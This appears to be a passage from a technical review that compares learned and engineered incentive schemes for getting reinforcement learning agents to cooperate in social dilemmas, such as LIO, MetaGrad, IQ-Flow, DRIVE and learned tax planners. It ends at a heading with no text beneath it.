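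In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, suppose the planner pays both agents u for cooperating and v for defecting. Raising u by one point raises each agent's probability of cooperating by k after the next update. Each agent's cooperation adds 1 point to the total, so the expected total rises by 2k. A LIO agent's expected gain is also 2k, because it counts only the 2 points it receives from the other agent's cooperation. If payments are free, the planner's incentives therefore follow the same path as in the LIO example.

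Baumann and colleagues tested the method in single-round games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and the other agent gains 3. The agents began with a 25% chance of cooperating and played 4,000 episodes. The planner could add or subtract up to 3 points. The table shows the final probability that both agents cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
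|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner with exact values | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Same, 4,000 episodes after switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner that can only redistribute rewards | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that estimates values from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation. Once cooperation was common, it stopped these payments and penalised defection instead. Defections were rare by then, so the total penalties were small. The agents went back to defecting when the planner was gone because they still needed the threat of penalties to cooperate. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium without incentives, so temporary intervention was enough.

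The redistributing planner averaged 69.2% in Stag Hunt, with a standard deviation of 45.3 percentage points, about what seven successes and three complete failures would produce. The failures probably come from the learning process, not from the limit on payments. Baumann and colleagues suggest that redistribution cannot make mutual cooperation more attractive or mutual defection less so, but in this game, moving slightly more than 1 point of payoff from a lone defector to a lone cooperator would make cooperation dominant.

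The result with estimated values is the most relevant to larger games, where exact values are rarely available. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner with estimated values achieved much less cooperation than the one with exact values and handed out more points per round (3.31 compared with 0.77). Both versions also assume access to the agents' policy parameters, although the planner could instead fit a model to each agent's observed actions.

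### MetaGrad: waiting for the update

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended learning-aware planning to games with many steps. Its method, MetaGrad, is a centralized version of LIO. A network with parameters η takes the game state and the agents' actions as input and outputs the incentives.

The planner's task can be described as a two-level problem. At the upper level, the planner chooses the incentive parameters η to maximise J, the expected discounted welfare minus the cost of incentives. At the lower level, each agent chooses its policy parameters θᵢ to maximise its own return, including the incentives that η produces. Solving this directly would mean training the agents to convergence under one incentive function, measuring welfare, changing η a little and starting again. With reinforcement learners,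 that would take far too many episodes.

MetaGrad instead changes η after every policy update. If θ̂ᵢ are agent i's parameters after the update, the planner follows the gradient

Σᵢ (dθ̂ᵢ/dη)ᵀ(dJ/dθ̂ᵢ) − d(cost)/dη

This is the chain rule from LIO, with social welfare in place of the giver's own reward. The planner again measures the result in a fresh episode after the agents update. The agents use that episode for their next update, so the measurement requires no extra play. Baumann's planner instead predicts the result from the agents' current policies.

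MetaGrad needs the agents' policy parameters and gradients, or good substitutes fitted to their behaviour. It also needs each agent's reward to be a differentiable function of the incentive. Taxes meet this condition, as direct payments do, because the planner can trace how a change in a tax rate affects the agent's income, then its utility, and then its policy update.

### IQ-Flow: changing which action pays best

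Incentive Q-Flow, or IQ-Flow (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023), does not use the agents' policy updates. It is designed to make the action that is best for the group also the best choice for each selfish agent. The planner needs records of what the agents observed, did and earned, but it needs no access to their parameters and no assumptions about their learning algorithms.

From these records, the planner trains networks to estimate three values for each action an agent could take, given the others' actions:

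- the agent's future extrinsic reward;
- the agent's future reward with incentives included;
- the future sum of everyone's extrinsic rewards.

The records come from agents that may be behaving badly, so averaging past results would undervalue good actions. IQ-Flow uses an existing method, Implicit Q-Learning, which gives more weight to outcomes that exceed the current estimate. This moves the estimates toward the best behaviour in the data without the planner having to try new actions.

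For each recorded situation, the planner compares the action with the highest value for the group to the action with the highest value for the agent once incentives are included. If they differ, the planner changes the incentives to raise the agent's estimated value of the group's best action relative to its other actions. If they match, the main training signal is zero. Two optional penalty terms discourage unnecessary or excessive incentives.

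In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is always worth 1 point more to the group than defecting. With incentives, it is worth u − v − 1 more to the agent. IQ-Flow therefore widens the gap between the two payments until it passes 1, after which widening it further does not improve the objective. This avoids the overpayment in the LIO example, but gradient learners respond slowly to a gap just above 1.

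IQ-Flow also uses a meta-gradient, but computes it through an update of the planner's own value estimates. This replaces a model of how the agents learn with a model of what a reward-maximising agent would choose. The method works without knowledge of the agents' learning rules, provided that the agents eventually find the actions that earn them the most reward. Guresti and colleagues first tested it on repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. By the end of training, the estimated values showed neither greed nor fear in any of the three games.

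### Results in Escape Room

Escape Room is a hard test for a planner because incentives below a threshold achieve nothing. With n agents, of whom m must pull the lever, the best outcome has m agents lose 1 each while the other n − m leave and gain 10 each. The total is 10(n − m) − m. A planner has to pay each puller slightly more than 1, written 1 + ε, so its best score after payments is

10(n − m) − m − m(1 + ε)

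With five agents and two required pullers, this is 30 − 2 − 2 = 26, ignoring the small ε. With ten agents and five pullers, it is 50 − 5 − 5 = 40. When agents pay each other, the payments cancel in the group total, so nothing is subtracted.

| Agents | Pullers needed | Best total before payments | Best total after a planner's payments | Methods reported to reach or approach the best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
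| 2 | 1 | 9 | 8 | LIO |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 | LIO |
| 5 | 2 | 28 | 26 | MetaGrad, IQ-Flow |
| 5 | 3 | 17 | 14 | LIO |
| 10 | 5 | 45 | 40 | MetaGrad, IQ-Flow |

LIO came close to 9 with two agents and 8 with three, over 20 runs of each. Yang and colleagues compared it with ordinary policy gradient agents that could also give rewards as one of their actions. Some could give only a fixed amount of 1.1, 1.5 or 2, and others could choose any amount up to 2. These agents sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. LOLA agents with the same ability to give rewards were similarly unreliable.

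An asymmetric version separates giving incentives from deciding who should pull the lever. Only agent 1 can use the door, and it loses reward at every step until agent 2 pulls the lever. Agent 2 loses reward by moving and can gain only from rewards that agent 1 gives it. In the role of agent 1, LIO quickly approached the best total of 9, while an ordinary learner with a give-reward action stayed at its worst possible outcome. A LOLA agent found the solution in two of 20 runs.

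One giver in this version improved without modeling how the recipient learned. It kept its policy fixed over many of the recipient's episodes, then updated it using the average reward from test episodes at the end, so the incentives had time to take effect before the giver evaluated them. It learned much more slowly than LIO, and the researchers had to pair it with a fast, simple learner to keep the waiting periods manageable. The approach would be harder to use if several agents had to give incentives to each other, but it is direct evidence that a giver can wait for the recipient to learn instead of modeling its learning.

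LIO also benefited from agent 2's slowness to change. Agent 2's average reward stayed below zero, so the incentives it received did not always make up for what it lost by moving. Yang and colleagues explain that once agent 2 had formed a habit of pulling the lever and was exploring less, it might not go back to standing still even when the incentives were too small. A planner that only compares the values of actions would not learn that it could give smaller incentives at the recipient's expense.

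For the larger games, Yang, Wang and colleagues ran each method eight times. MetaGrad converged to about 26 with five agents and about 40 with ten. In a two-agent game, it gave the agent that ended up pulling the lever an incentive slightly above 1 during most of training, and it learned to give the other agent none.

A planner that learned incentives by ordinary reinforcement learning did not solve the game reliably, either with continuous payments or with any of three sets of fixed amounts. Only one of the eight runs succeeded, and it used the same random seed as the hyperparameter search, which had earlier chosen the learning rates and other settings. A random seed fixes the chance events in a run, including the network's starting weights. The search may therefore have found settings that happened to work for that seed, so the other seven runs are better evidence of how the method performs.

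Baumann's method also had trouble when the game lasted more than one step. In the two-agent Escape Room, it learned more slowly than MetaGrad and became numerically unstable, so the researchers stopped its runs after 6,000 episodes. Predicting an update was apparently less reliable there than measuring its effect, although MetaGrad's designers ran the test.

Guresti and colleagues report that IQ-Flow reached totals of 28 with five agents and 45 with ten. These totals leave out payments, so they reflect the same behaviour as MetaGrad's 26 and 40. MetaGrad also reached 28 in their five-agent tests, but later than IQ-Flow. With ten agents, they could not reproduce MetaGrad's published success, and their version did about as badly as agents without incentives. IQ-Flow was also faster than the published MetaGrad run.

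The replication might have failed because of a difference in implementation, but the failure makes MetaGrad's ten-agent result less certain than its five-agent result. IQ-Flow's success in both games is the strongest evidence here that a planner can work without access to the agents' learning process.

### Why an ordinary planner can set taxes

Ordinary reinforcement learning has worked much better for a planner that sets taxes. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained both the planner and the taxpayers with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much a policy changes in each update. The planner has no model of how the agents learn and does not differentiate through their updates.

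In the main simulation, Gather-Trade-Build, agents collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Each agent's utility rises with its coins and falls with the labour it performs. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner picks a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the agents later receive equal shares of the revenue. The planner receives a reward for increasing a chosen measure of social welfare, such as total income multiplied by an equality score.

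According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this kind of training is unstable because the planner and the agents each change the problem that the other is trying to solve. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties gradually:

1. The agents first learned without taxes, while the cost of labour rose slowly. With full labour costs from the start, agents that had not yet learned to earn money could settle on doing nothing.
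2. The planner then entered with a maximum tax rate of 10%, which rose over time. This prevented early experiments with extreme taxes from removing the agents' reason to work.
3. A bonus for randomness (entropy regularization) kept the planner's early choices varied, so the agents experienced many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise.

The agents could see the current tax rates, so by the time the planner started optimising, their policies could respond to a new rate within the same episode, without another policy update. This largely removes the delay. If the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma could see an offer and had already learned to cooperate whenever it exceeded 1, the planner would get a total of −2 after offering 1.5 and −4 after offering nothing. The planner could learn from that difference with an ordinary policy gradient.

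Zheng and colleagues tested the method in a one-step economy of 100 agents, where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the optimal tax. The learned tax schedule closely matched the formula's, so an ordinary learner can find good incentives in some conditions.

Yang, Wang and colleagues used a planner based on *The AI Economist* (2020), the first version of this work, as their baseline in Gather-Trade-Build. MetaGrad achieved higher welfare, but its advantage was much smaller than in Escape Room. They explain that agents in the taxed economy can earn something under any tax, so the planner always gets a signal that reflects their behaviour. In Escape Room, payments of 0.1 and 0.9 both leave the door shut, so the planner gets no signal that 0.9 was closer to working.

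This explanation is probably incomplete. One of the ordinary planners in Escape Room could offer only 0 or 1.1 for each action, so every nonzero incentive was above the threshold, yet the planner still failed to learn reliably. Whether agents see the incentives before they act may matter as much. Taxpayers see the rates before they work, whereas Escape Room agents see only everyone's positions and discover an incentive after moving. Showing them the offers first would test this, but none of these Escape Room experiments did so.

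Tracking the next update can also mislead a planner when behaviour responds slowly. In one Gather-Trade-Build run, MetaGrad had raised welfare by episode 1,300 with taxes that made incomes nearly equal. The high earners then worked less, and productivity fell to its lowest point around episode 8,900. MetaGrad's one-update gradient did not predict this collapse, although MetaGrad later changed the taxes and productivity recovered.

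## Which approach has worked more reliably in experiments?

Neither approach has been clearly more reliable. Learned incentives beat inequity aversion in two-agent Cleanup, and learned taxes mostly did better than fixed ones in a simulated economy. But when the size of the rewards changed during training, an engineered exchange between agents was the most robust method. In each of these tests, the researchers had designed the winning method themselves, so the results depend partly on how they set up the others.

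### Payments against guilt in Cleanup

Yang and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Cleanup using LIO, inequity aversion or ordinary actor-critic learning, a policy gradient method that also trains a network to estimate future rewards. Two more baselines let actor-critic agents reward each other as one of their actions. The researchers used a map of 7 by 7 squares and a harder one of 10 by 10, where apples grew back more slowly and stopped growing at a lower level of waste. They ran each method five times.

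On both maps, the LIO pairs earned significantly more reward than pairs using inequity aversion or actor-critic learning, and nearly as much as a central system that controlled both agents and trained on their joint reward. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The actor-critic agents also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples, which left nobody cleaning the river while both were in the orchard.

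A central planner can produce the same division of labour. Yang, Wang and colleagues ran MetaGrad ten times on the 7 by 7 map, and it too performed nearly as well as the centrally controlled pair. When the planner instead learned incentives by ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents occasionally fired the cleaning beam but competed for every apple that appeared, and they ended with low welfare. The test supports learning-aware methods over learning-oblivious ones, but it did not include engineered incentives such as inequity aversion.

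### Was it a fair test of inequity aversion?

The LIO experiment is stronger evidence that LIO works in a small version of Cleanup than that inequity aversion fails there. Hughes and colleagues had already found that guilt works in Cleanup, but they used five agents, longer-range consequences and a beam for fining others. Yang and colleagues used two agents and disabled the beam, which in their version temporarily removes an agent from play. They also prevented agents from turning, so an agent has to walk to the river to clean it and can't clean from the edge of the orchard. This restriction makes the dilemma harder for every method.

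The missing fining beam probably did little harm to the inequity-averse agents, because Yang and colleagues set the envy weight to zero. In the original experiments, guilty agents cooperated by cleaning, and only envious agents depended on fines.

The number of agents may matter more. With two agents, the picker has only one agent to reward, and it soon runs out of apples if that agent stops cleaning. In a group of five, each picker would do better if another picker rewarded the cleaners, so giving rewards could itself become a social dilemma.

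Yang and colleagues tuned the exploration and learning rates of every method separately, but they ran inequity aversion at a single guilt weight of 0.05, the best value from the five-agent game. That weight has less effect in a short episode. In a long episode, the fading totals that agents compare grow to about 16.8 times the lead per step, so a weight of 0.05 acts like 0.84. In a 50-step episode, the totals start from zero and average only about 11.7 times the lead, so the weight acts like 0.59 at most. A lone picker therefore still keeps about 40% of the value of its apples after guilt, while a lone cleaner gets nothing.

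A guilt weight of 0.1 would have raised the penalty above the value of the apples. It's hard to say whether the agents would then have cleaned more or just picked less, but testing a few weights would have been an easy way to find out.

Five runs are also too few to say much about reliability. Even if all five succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 52% at 95% confidence. With 20 successes in 20 runs, the limit would be 17%.

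### A learned incentive against a shared reward

Guresti and colleagues tested IQ-Flow, the planner that needs no access to the agents' learning process, in the same two-agent game on the 7 by 7 map. They compared it with MetaGrad and with a pair of separate actor-critic learners that each received the group's total reward. They treated the pair's score as the upper bound. Yang and colleagues took their upper bound from a single system that controlled both agents, so the two bounds are not quite the same.

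IQ-Flow reached the bound in its good runs, and MetaGrad came close. The two planners gave the cleaner similar amounts of reward. MetaGrad also rewarded the picker, which needed no added incentive, while IQ-Flow learned to give it none.

IQ-Flow was less dependable than this suggests. Its results varied a lot toward the end of ordinary training, which the researchers attribute to the agents' policies becoming "too disconnected from the mechanism". They therefore reset the agents every 1,000 episodes, while the planner kept what it had learned. They also sampled scores only every 500 episodes, to exclude the drop after each reset. That is reasonable for judging the incentives, but anyone who deployed the planner among other people's agents could not reset them and would have to accept the drops in scores.

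In a further test, the researchers froze a trained incentive function and used it to train new agents. These agents learned much faster than agents with a shared reward and ended with a higher score, so the shared reward was evidently not a true upper bound. It probably did worse because of the credit assignment problem, which the frozen function avoids by rewarding the cleaner for cleaning.

The comparison of learning speed leaves out the episodes used to train the incentive function, so it overstates the saving in episodes for anyone who needs the function only once. But a frozen function can't change while the agents learn, which removes one source of the instability in the earlier runs.

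### Learned taxes against fixed taxes

The Gather-Trade-Build economy is a much larger test. Yang, Wang and colleagues used a 15 by 15 map and episodes of 100 steps. They measured welfare as productivity (the agents' total coins) times equality, summed over all steps. They compared MetaGrad with a planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, as in *The AI Economist*, and with a fixed schedule of US federal income tax rates. They ran each method four times, for 200,000 episodes per run.

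When all agents started untrained, MetaGrad produced the highest welfare. Compared with the federal rates, it taxed the lowest incomes much more heavily and the next bracket less. It didn't single out the highest bracket, which in one run had the lowest rate. Highly skilled agents paid less tax and built more houses. Equality was lower than under the federal rates, but the gain in productivity outweighed this. Less skilled agents were also better off, both before and after redistribution, because they sold more materials to the builders. The ordinary planner collected more tax than MetaGrad from agents of every skill level, and agents built and traded less under it.

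The results were less consistent when the researchers used a curriculum like that of Zheng and colleagues. It began with an untaxed economy and, for the ordinary planner, raised a cap on tax rates over 8,000 episodes. Three of MetaGrad's four runs again beat the federal rates, but in the fourth, welfare dropped abruptly at around episode 150,000. This result shows only that such failures happen, because with one failure in four runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 81%.

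Welfare under the ordinary planner was high near episode 25,000, then fell back and ended no higher than under the federal rates. In the original experiments by Zheng and colleagues, a planner of this kind had outperformed those rates. Yang, Wang and colleagues suspect that suddenly introducing a planner into a working economy does more harm than good, and that the extra settings a curriculum adds are hard to tune. They reimplemented the planner from what Zheng and colleagues had published and used a smaller map than the original 25 by 25, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

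Under the curriculum, the fixed rates were the most stable of the three. Agents that face fixed rates still have to learn, but the taxes don't change while they do. The fixed rates were also easy to beat on welfare, because nobody had designed them for this economy. A designer could have tried a few dozen fixed schedules in the simulator and kept the best one. The experiment didn't test how much of MetaGrad's advantage would remain against that schedule, which is the most useful comparison for someone choosing between an engineered and a learned tax.

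### An exchange that reverses exploitation

All of these tests kept the environment's rewards fixed. Altmann and colleagues changed them during training to test DRIVE, their engineered exchange of reward differences.

As in MATE, an agent checks at each step whether things have gone at least as well as it expected. If so, it sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward in the current epoch (a block of training episodes) and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

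Suppose that agent 1 keeps defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma while agent 2 keeps cooperating. Agent 1 gets 0, which passes the check, so it sends 0. Agent 2 gets −3, which fails the check, so it sends nothing of its own. Its average is also −3, so it replies with −3 − 0 = −3. The rewards used for training are then:

- agent 1: 0 + (−3) = −3
- agent 2: −3 − (−3) = 0

The two agents have swapped payoffs. The same happens with any payoffs T for the lone defector and S for the lone cooperator. The difference is S − T, so the defector gets T + (S − T) = S and the cooperator gets S − (S − T) = T. If both agents always cooperate or always defect, their averages equal their rewards, the difference is zero and nothing changes. The payoffs become:

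| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now better by 2 points whatever the other agent does. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number multiplies this advantage too, and adding a constant to every payoff leaves it as it was. (The extended abstract by Altmann and colleagues prints the two signs the other way round, which would give the lone defector 3 points. The full version has them right.)

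The full swap happens only if the cooperator's average is −3, which requires the other agent to have exploited it throughout the epoch. More generally, if the exploited agent's average is m, the defector gets m and the cooperator gets −3 − m. Cooperation is then better by −1 − m in both columns. For two agents that have been choosing at random, m is −1.5 and the advantage is half a point. After a long spell of mutual cooperation, m is close to −1 and a single defection barely lowers the defector's reward. The penalty grows if the agent keeps defecting, because the exploited agent's average falls.

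Altmann and colleagues chose averages so that one lucky or unlucky step doesn't trigger a large transfer. They point out that their proof concerns incentives and does not guarantee that learning converges. In larger groups, each agent uses only the lowest difference it receives and the lowest it sends. The penalty therefore depends on the most exploited neighbour and doesn't shrink as the group grows.

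### Rewards that drift

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with LIO, MATE, inequity aversion and ordinary learners in four games: the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two agents, Coins with four and Harvest with twelve. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes each. Because the rewards would change, they measured cooperation by behaviour. In Coins, for example, they used the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour.

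With constant rewards, LIO, MATE and DRIVE all sustained cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the engineered exchanges, MATE and DRIVE, did best in both versions of Coins and in Harvest. DRIVE was slightly ahead in four-agent Coins, and MATE was ahead in Harvest. In two-agent Coins, LIO agents cooperated less than agents trained with POLA, a later variant of LOLA, did in published results.

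The researchers then multiplied the rewards by a number that changed from epoch to epoch. They used four schedules, one of which also added a tiny constant. None of the schedules changes which action is best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, except when the multiplier reaches zero.

DRIVE's learning curves barely changed under three of the schedules. Under the fourth, a damped cosine wave, cooperation dipped whenever the multiplier neared zero, then recovered. MATE withstood only the linear increase, and only in Harvest. In all other cases its cooperation fell considerably, sometimes below that of ordinary learners, and it did not recover from the dips under the cosine schedule. LIO's cooperation fell considerably in every game except four-agent Coins.

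The size of MATE's token explains its failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to Altmann and colleagues, the token has to be at least as large as both P − S and a third of T − R, which with these payoffs means at least 1. They used a token of exactly 1, so any increase in the payoffs makes it too small.

### What a payment cap of 3 allows

LIO's incentive network has a similar limit, even though it learns what rewards to give. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its strongest incentive to cooperate is its maximum reward of 3 for cooperating and nothing for defecting. The gain from defecting grows with the payoffs, so a reward of 3 outweighs it only while the payoffs are less than three times their original size. Beyond that, no setting of the network's parameters makes cooperation the better choice in a single round.

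The table applies this limit to the four schedules.

| Schedule | Payoffs multiplied by | Can a payment of 3 outweigh the gain from defecting? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | 1, rising to 5 | Until epoch 2,000 |
| Stepwise increase | 10, rising to 14 | Never |
| Exponential decay | 1, falling to 0.02 | Always |
| Damped cosine | Between 0 and 1 | Whenever there is a gain |

Altmann and colleagues set the cap once for each game, at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 in Coins and 0.25 in Harvest, and did not report raising it in any of these tests. They also chose the settings that all the methods shared, such as the number of episodes per epoch, in games with constant rewards. Under the stepwise schedule, the fixed cap leaves LIO agents with a problem that their payments can't solve. The experiment simulates the position of an operator who doesn't know that rewards have grown. An operator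 who knew that they had grown tenfold could raise the cap tenfold, and LIO might then do much better.

The cap doesn't explain why LIO was especially sensitive to the damped cosine, under which the payoffs never exceed their original size. The problem may be that when the payoffs are close to zero, a giver gains almost nothing from the other agent's cooperation, but its objective still includes the full penalty for giving incentives. The updates would then push the incentives down, and the giver would have to learn to give them again when the payoffs return.

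LIO's robustness in four-agent Coins also needs careful interpretation. Under the stepwise schedule, a coin is worth at least 10 points, while the three other agents together can give an agent at most 6 points for leaving it. If LIO agents cooperated as much under that schedule as they did with constant rewards, the incentives probably weren't contributing much to cooperation with constant rewards either.

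### Engineered incentives that scale

The experiment is an even poorer test of inequity aversion. Altmann and colleagues used an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05, which Hughes and colleagues had found in games with delayed consequences. In Altmann and colleagues' payoff table for inequity aversion, these weights lower the lone defector's payoff from 0 to only −0.15, and the lone cooperator's from −3 to −18. The slope of an agent's expected utility with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −16 + 15.15θ₂, where θ₂ is the other agent's probability of cooperating. This slope is negative even when the other agent always cooperates, so the agents learn to defect with or without drift.

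With other weights, such as a guilt weight of 1 and no envy, two agents that start at 0.5 move toward cooperation. They still do if the payoffs double, because the guilt penalty doubles too. Reward exchange scales with the payoffs in the same way.

Whether a person or a network sets an incentive therefore has little effect on how well it works when payoffs change scale. MATE's token and LIO's cap are both fixed numbers of points, and both failed when the payoffs grew. DRIVE, guilt and reward exchange all set the incentive as a share of actual rewards. A learned incentive could do the same if its network output a multiple of recent rewards, but Altmann and colleagues did not test such a version of LIO.

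The analysis covers changes that multiply all rewards by the same positive number or add the same number to all of them. It leaves out other changes, such as capping rewards or altering them in only some situations.

### Settings that LIO depends on

LIO has several other settings besides its cap, and Yang and colleagues chose them separately for each game:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Escape Room | Cleanup |
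|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum payment | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight on the cost of payments | 0 | 1, with a separate learning rate | 0.0001 |
| Lowest exploration rate | 0.01 | 0.1 with two agents, 0.3 with three | 0.05 |
| Episodes until exploration falls to that rate | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 on the small map, 1,000 on the large one |

The cost weight needs the most careful tuning, because too large a value drives the incentives to zero before the recipient has learned to respond to them. Yang and colleagues call the weight "a sensitive parameter" and suggest adjusting it automatically during training.

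Exploration seriously disrupts a group that already cooperates, but without it the giver stops learning what it should and shouldn't reward. In the three-agent Escape Room, each agent picks one of its three actions at random 30% of the time, so an agent that has settled on the lever still does something else in a fifth of its moves during training.

In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues saw an agent begin to reward unhelpful behavior as training continued. At several points in training, they tested the agent that became the apple picker against three scripted partners. One partner cleaned successfully, one fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one moved around in the river without cleaning. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the picker gave significantly more reward to the successful cleaner than to the partner that missed. After 40,000 episodes, it was also rewarding missed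 shots.

This probably happened because the picker's real partner had by then learned to clean properly and hardly ever missed. The meta-gradient can only correct a reward for something the recipient actually does, so nothing kept the reward for misses low. This does no harm while the partner keeps cleaning. But if the partner's aim got worse, or another agent replaced it, the picker would reward useless behaviour until it relearned the difference. In Escape Room, where exploration never fell below 0.1, the rewards stayed correct.

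Wrong payments can also disturb a recipient that already cooperates. In one Cleanup test, an agent that had been cleaning consistently stopped for a while near episode 30,000. Yang and colleagues explain that exploring agents sometimes receive payments for the wrong actions, which changes their behaviour.

Engineered incentives avoid this kind of forgetting because their rules don't change. They also have sensitive settings, such as the guilt weight and MATE's token, but a designer can often work out in advance what a given value will do. DRIVE has no incentive size to set, though its agents still need learning rates and network sizes.

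### Replications and larger groups

Most independent checks of the learned methods come from researchers testing their own methods. Altmann and colleagues confirmed that LIO agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the payoffs are kept at their original size. Guresti and colleagues reproduced MetaGrad's success in Cleanup and the five-agent Escape Room, but not in the ten-agent version. Yang, Wang and colleagues could not get the ordinary tax planner to outperform the federal rates. Lee and colleagues left two methods out of their tournament after failing to reproduce them.

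Researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own, so some of these failures may come from poor settings. The failures are still evidence about reliability, because a practitioner who adopts someone else's published method may also tune it poorly.

The largest direct comparison of LIO with engineered exchanges used the twelve-agent Harvest game, where both MATE and DRIVE beat LIO. But the cap on the incentives agents could give each other may have held LIO back, even with constant rewards. Yang and colleagues had set the cap high enough to outweigh both the penalties in a game and whatever an agent gives up by cooperating, while Altmann and colleagues set it to the largest penalty alone. In Harvest this was 0.25, presumably because an agent hit by a beam loses 0.01 points per step for 25 steps. An agent that leaves an apple on the tree gives up 1 point, so making up for that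 immediately would take the maximum incentive from at least four of the eleven other agents.

Reward exchange, an engineered incentive, also worked in the seven-agent games of Willis and colleagues, but those experiments did not include a learned incentive. The Cleanup results in the LIO, MetaGrad and IQ-Flow papers come from pairs of agents. Comparing LIO with a tuned version of inequity aversion in a seven-agent Clean Up, with LIO's incentive cap at least as high as the value of an apple, would be more informative than any of the comparisons above.

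## What must each approach know, and who has to agree to it?

Most experiments with incentive functions run in a single simulator, whose operator can read every agent's rewards and network parameters and add any term to any reward function. When the agents have different owners, some or all of this may be impossible. The table compares what the main schemes need.

| | Knowledge of the dilemma | Others' rewards | Common reward scale | Others' parameters or gradients | Differentiable incentives | Recipients that learn by gradient steps |
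|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment | Payoffs, and what counts as cooperating | No | No | No | No | No |
| Inequity aversion | Enough to set the weights | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reward exchange | Enough to set the share | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| MATE | Enough to set the token | No | One token must suit everyone | No | No | No |
| LIO | Enough to set the cap | Yes | For the cost of payments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
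| Decentralised LIO | Enough to set the cap | Yes | For the cost of payments | Fitted from behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| MetaGrad | How to measure welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes, or fitted | Yes | Yes |
| IQ-Flow | How to measure welfare | Yes | Yes | No | Only in the planner's own estimates | No |
| Formal contracts | A suitable family of contracts | In the proof | Yes | No | No | No |

### Rewards, scales and gradients

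Learning an incentive reduces how much the designer has to know about the dilemma, but the designer still has to know something. LIO learns to reward pulling the lever without being programmed to do so. Its designer still has to set the maximum reward higher than what an agent gives up by cooperating, which requires at least a rough idea of the payoffs.

Most schemes require access to other agents' rewards. Yang and colleagues, for example, gave each inequity-averse agent in their Cleanup runs an extra input listing everyone's smoothed rewards. MATE is the main exception, since each agent checks only its own reward and gets the other information it needs from the tokens.

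Seeing the rewards is not enough if the agents measure them in different units. Suppose agent 2's owner in the Prisoner's Dilemma switches to a unit a tenth the size, so all of agent 2's rewards become ten times larger. A selfish agent 2 would behave as before. But suppose both agents have a guilt weight of 0.5 and no envy, which made mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the original units. Mutual cooperation now gives agent 1 −1 and agent 2 −10, and agent 1's guilt term penalizes it for a lead that comes only from the units. When agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets −5.5 by cooperating and −15 by defecting. When agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets −3 by cooperating and −11 by defecting, so it always cooperates. Agent 2 always defects, because exploiting agent 1 gives it −1.5 after the guilt penalty, while cooperating would give it −10.

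A planner that adds up rewards has a similar problem, because agent 2's gains would count ten times as much in the total. LIO mostly avoids comparing agents' rewards, since a giver maximises its own extrinsic reward. The units matter again once the giver's objective includes a penalty for the rewards it gives. Yang and colleagues deliberately measure this penalty in the same units as extrinsic reward.

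The last two columns of the table come from the meta-gradient, which is calculated by differentiating through the recipients' policy updates. This requires a payment that can change by small amounts and affects the update smoothly. A punishment that an agent either imposes or doesn't has no such derivative, unless the giver adjusts the probability of imposing it. The recipients must also learn roughly according to the update formula, which people and agents that evolve by selection do not.

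### Fitting a model of the other agent

The decentralised version of LIO removes the need to read another agent's parameters. At the end of each episode, the giver looks for the parameters that make the recipient's observed actions most probable:

θ(fitted) = argmax Σₜ log π(aₜ|oₜ)

It then differentiates through a simulated policy update of this fitted copy as if it were the real one.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma without memory, fitting only requires counting how often the agent cooperated. If agent 2 cooperated in three of five rounds, the fitted probability is 0.6. Yang and colleagues used five-round episodes for this game. With a true probability of 0.5, an estimate from five rounds has a standard error of 0.22, about twice the change from a single update in the earlier examples. A giver can average over more episodes, but then its copy lags behind a recipient that is still learning.

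This may partly explain why the decentralised version took longer to solve Escape Room with two agents and with three, though Yang and colleagues don't say how much longer. Fitting a model is also easy in Escape Room, because everyone sees everyone's position and all agents disclose their actions before incentives are given. In Cleanup, a giver would have to fit a network that reads images, but the comparison there used only the version with direct access.

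The giver still has to observe or estimate what the recipient saw, did and earned, and know that it learns by reinforcement. Yang and colleagues argue that this holds wherever incentives are feasible, since a rational giver needs the same information. That seems too strong, because a giver who pays a recipient for pulling a lever has to see the lever move, but doesn't need to know what the recipient observes or what else it earns.

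The giver may not need to know the recipient's extrinsic reward. Incentives are added to that reward, so in a plain policy gradient update, a slightly larger incentive has the same effect whatever the extrinsic reward is. The giver uses the extrinsic reward only to predict the recipient's updated policy, which it could estimate from the fresh episode instead. Yang and colleagues did not test this version.

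### Refusing, ignoring and gaming an incentive

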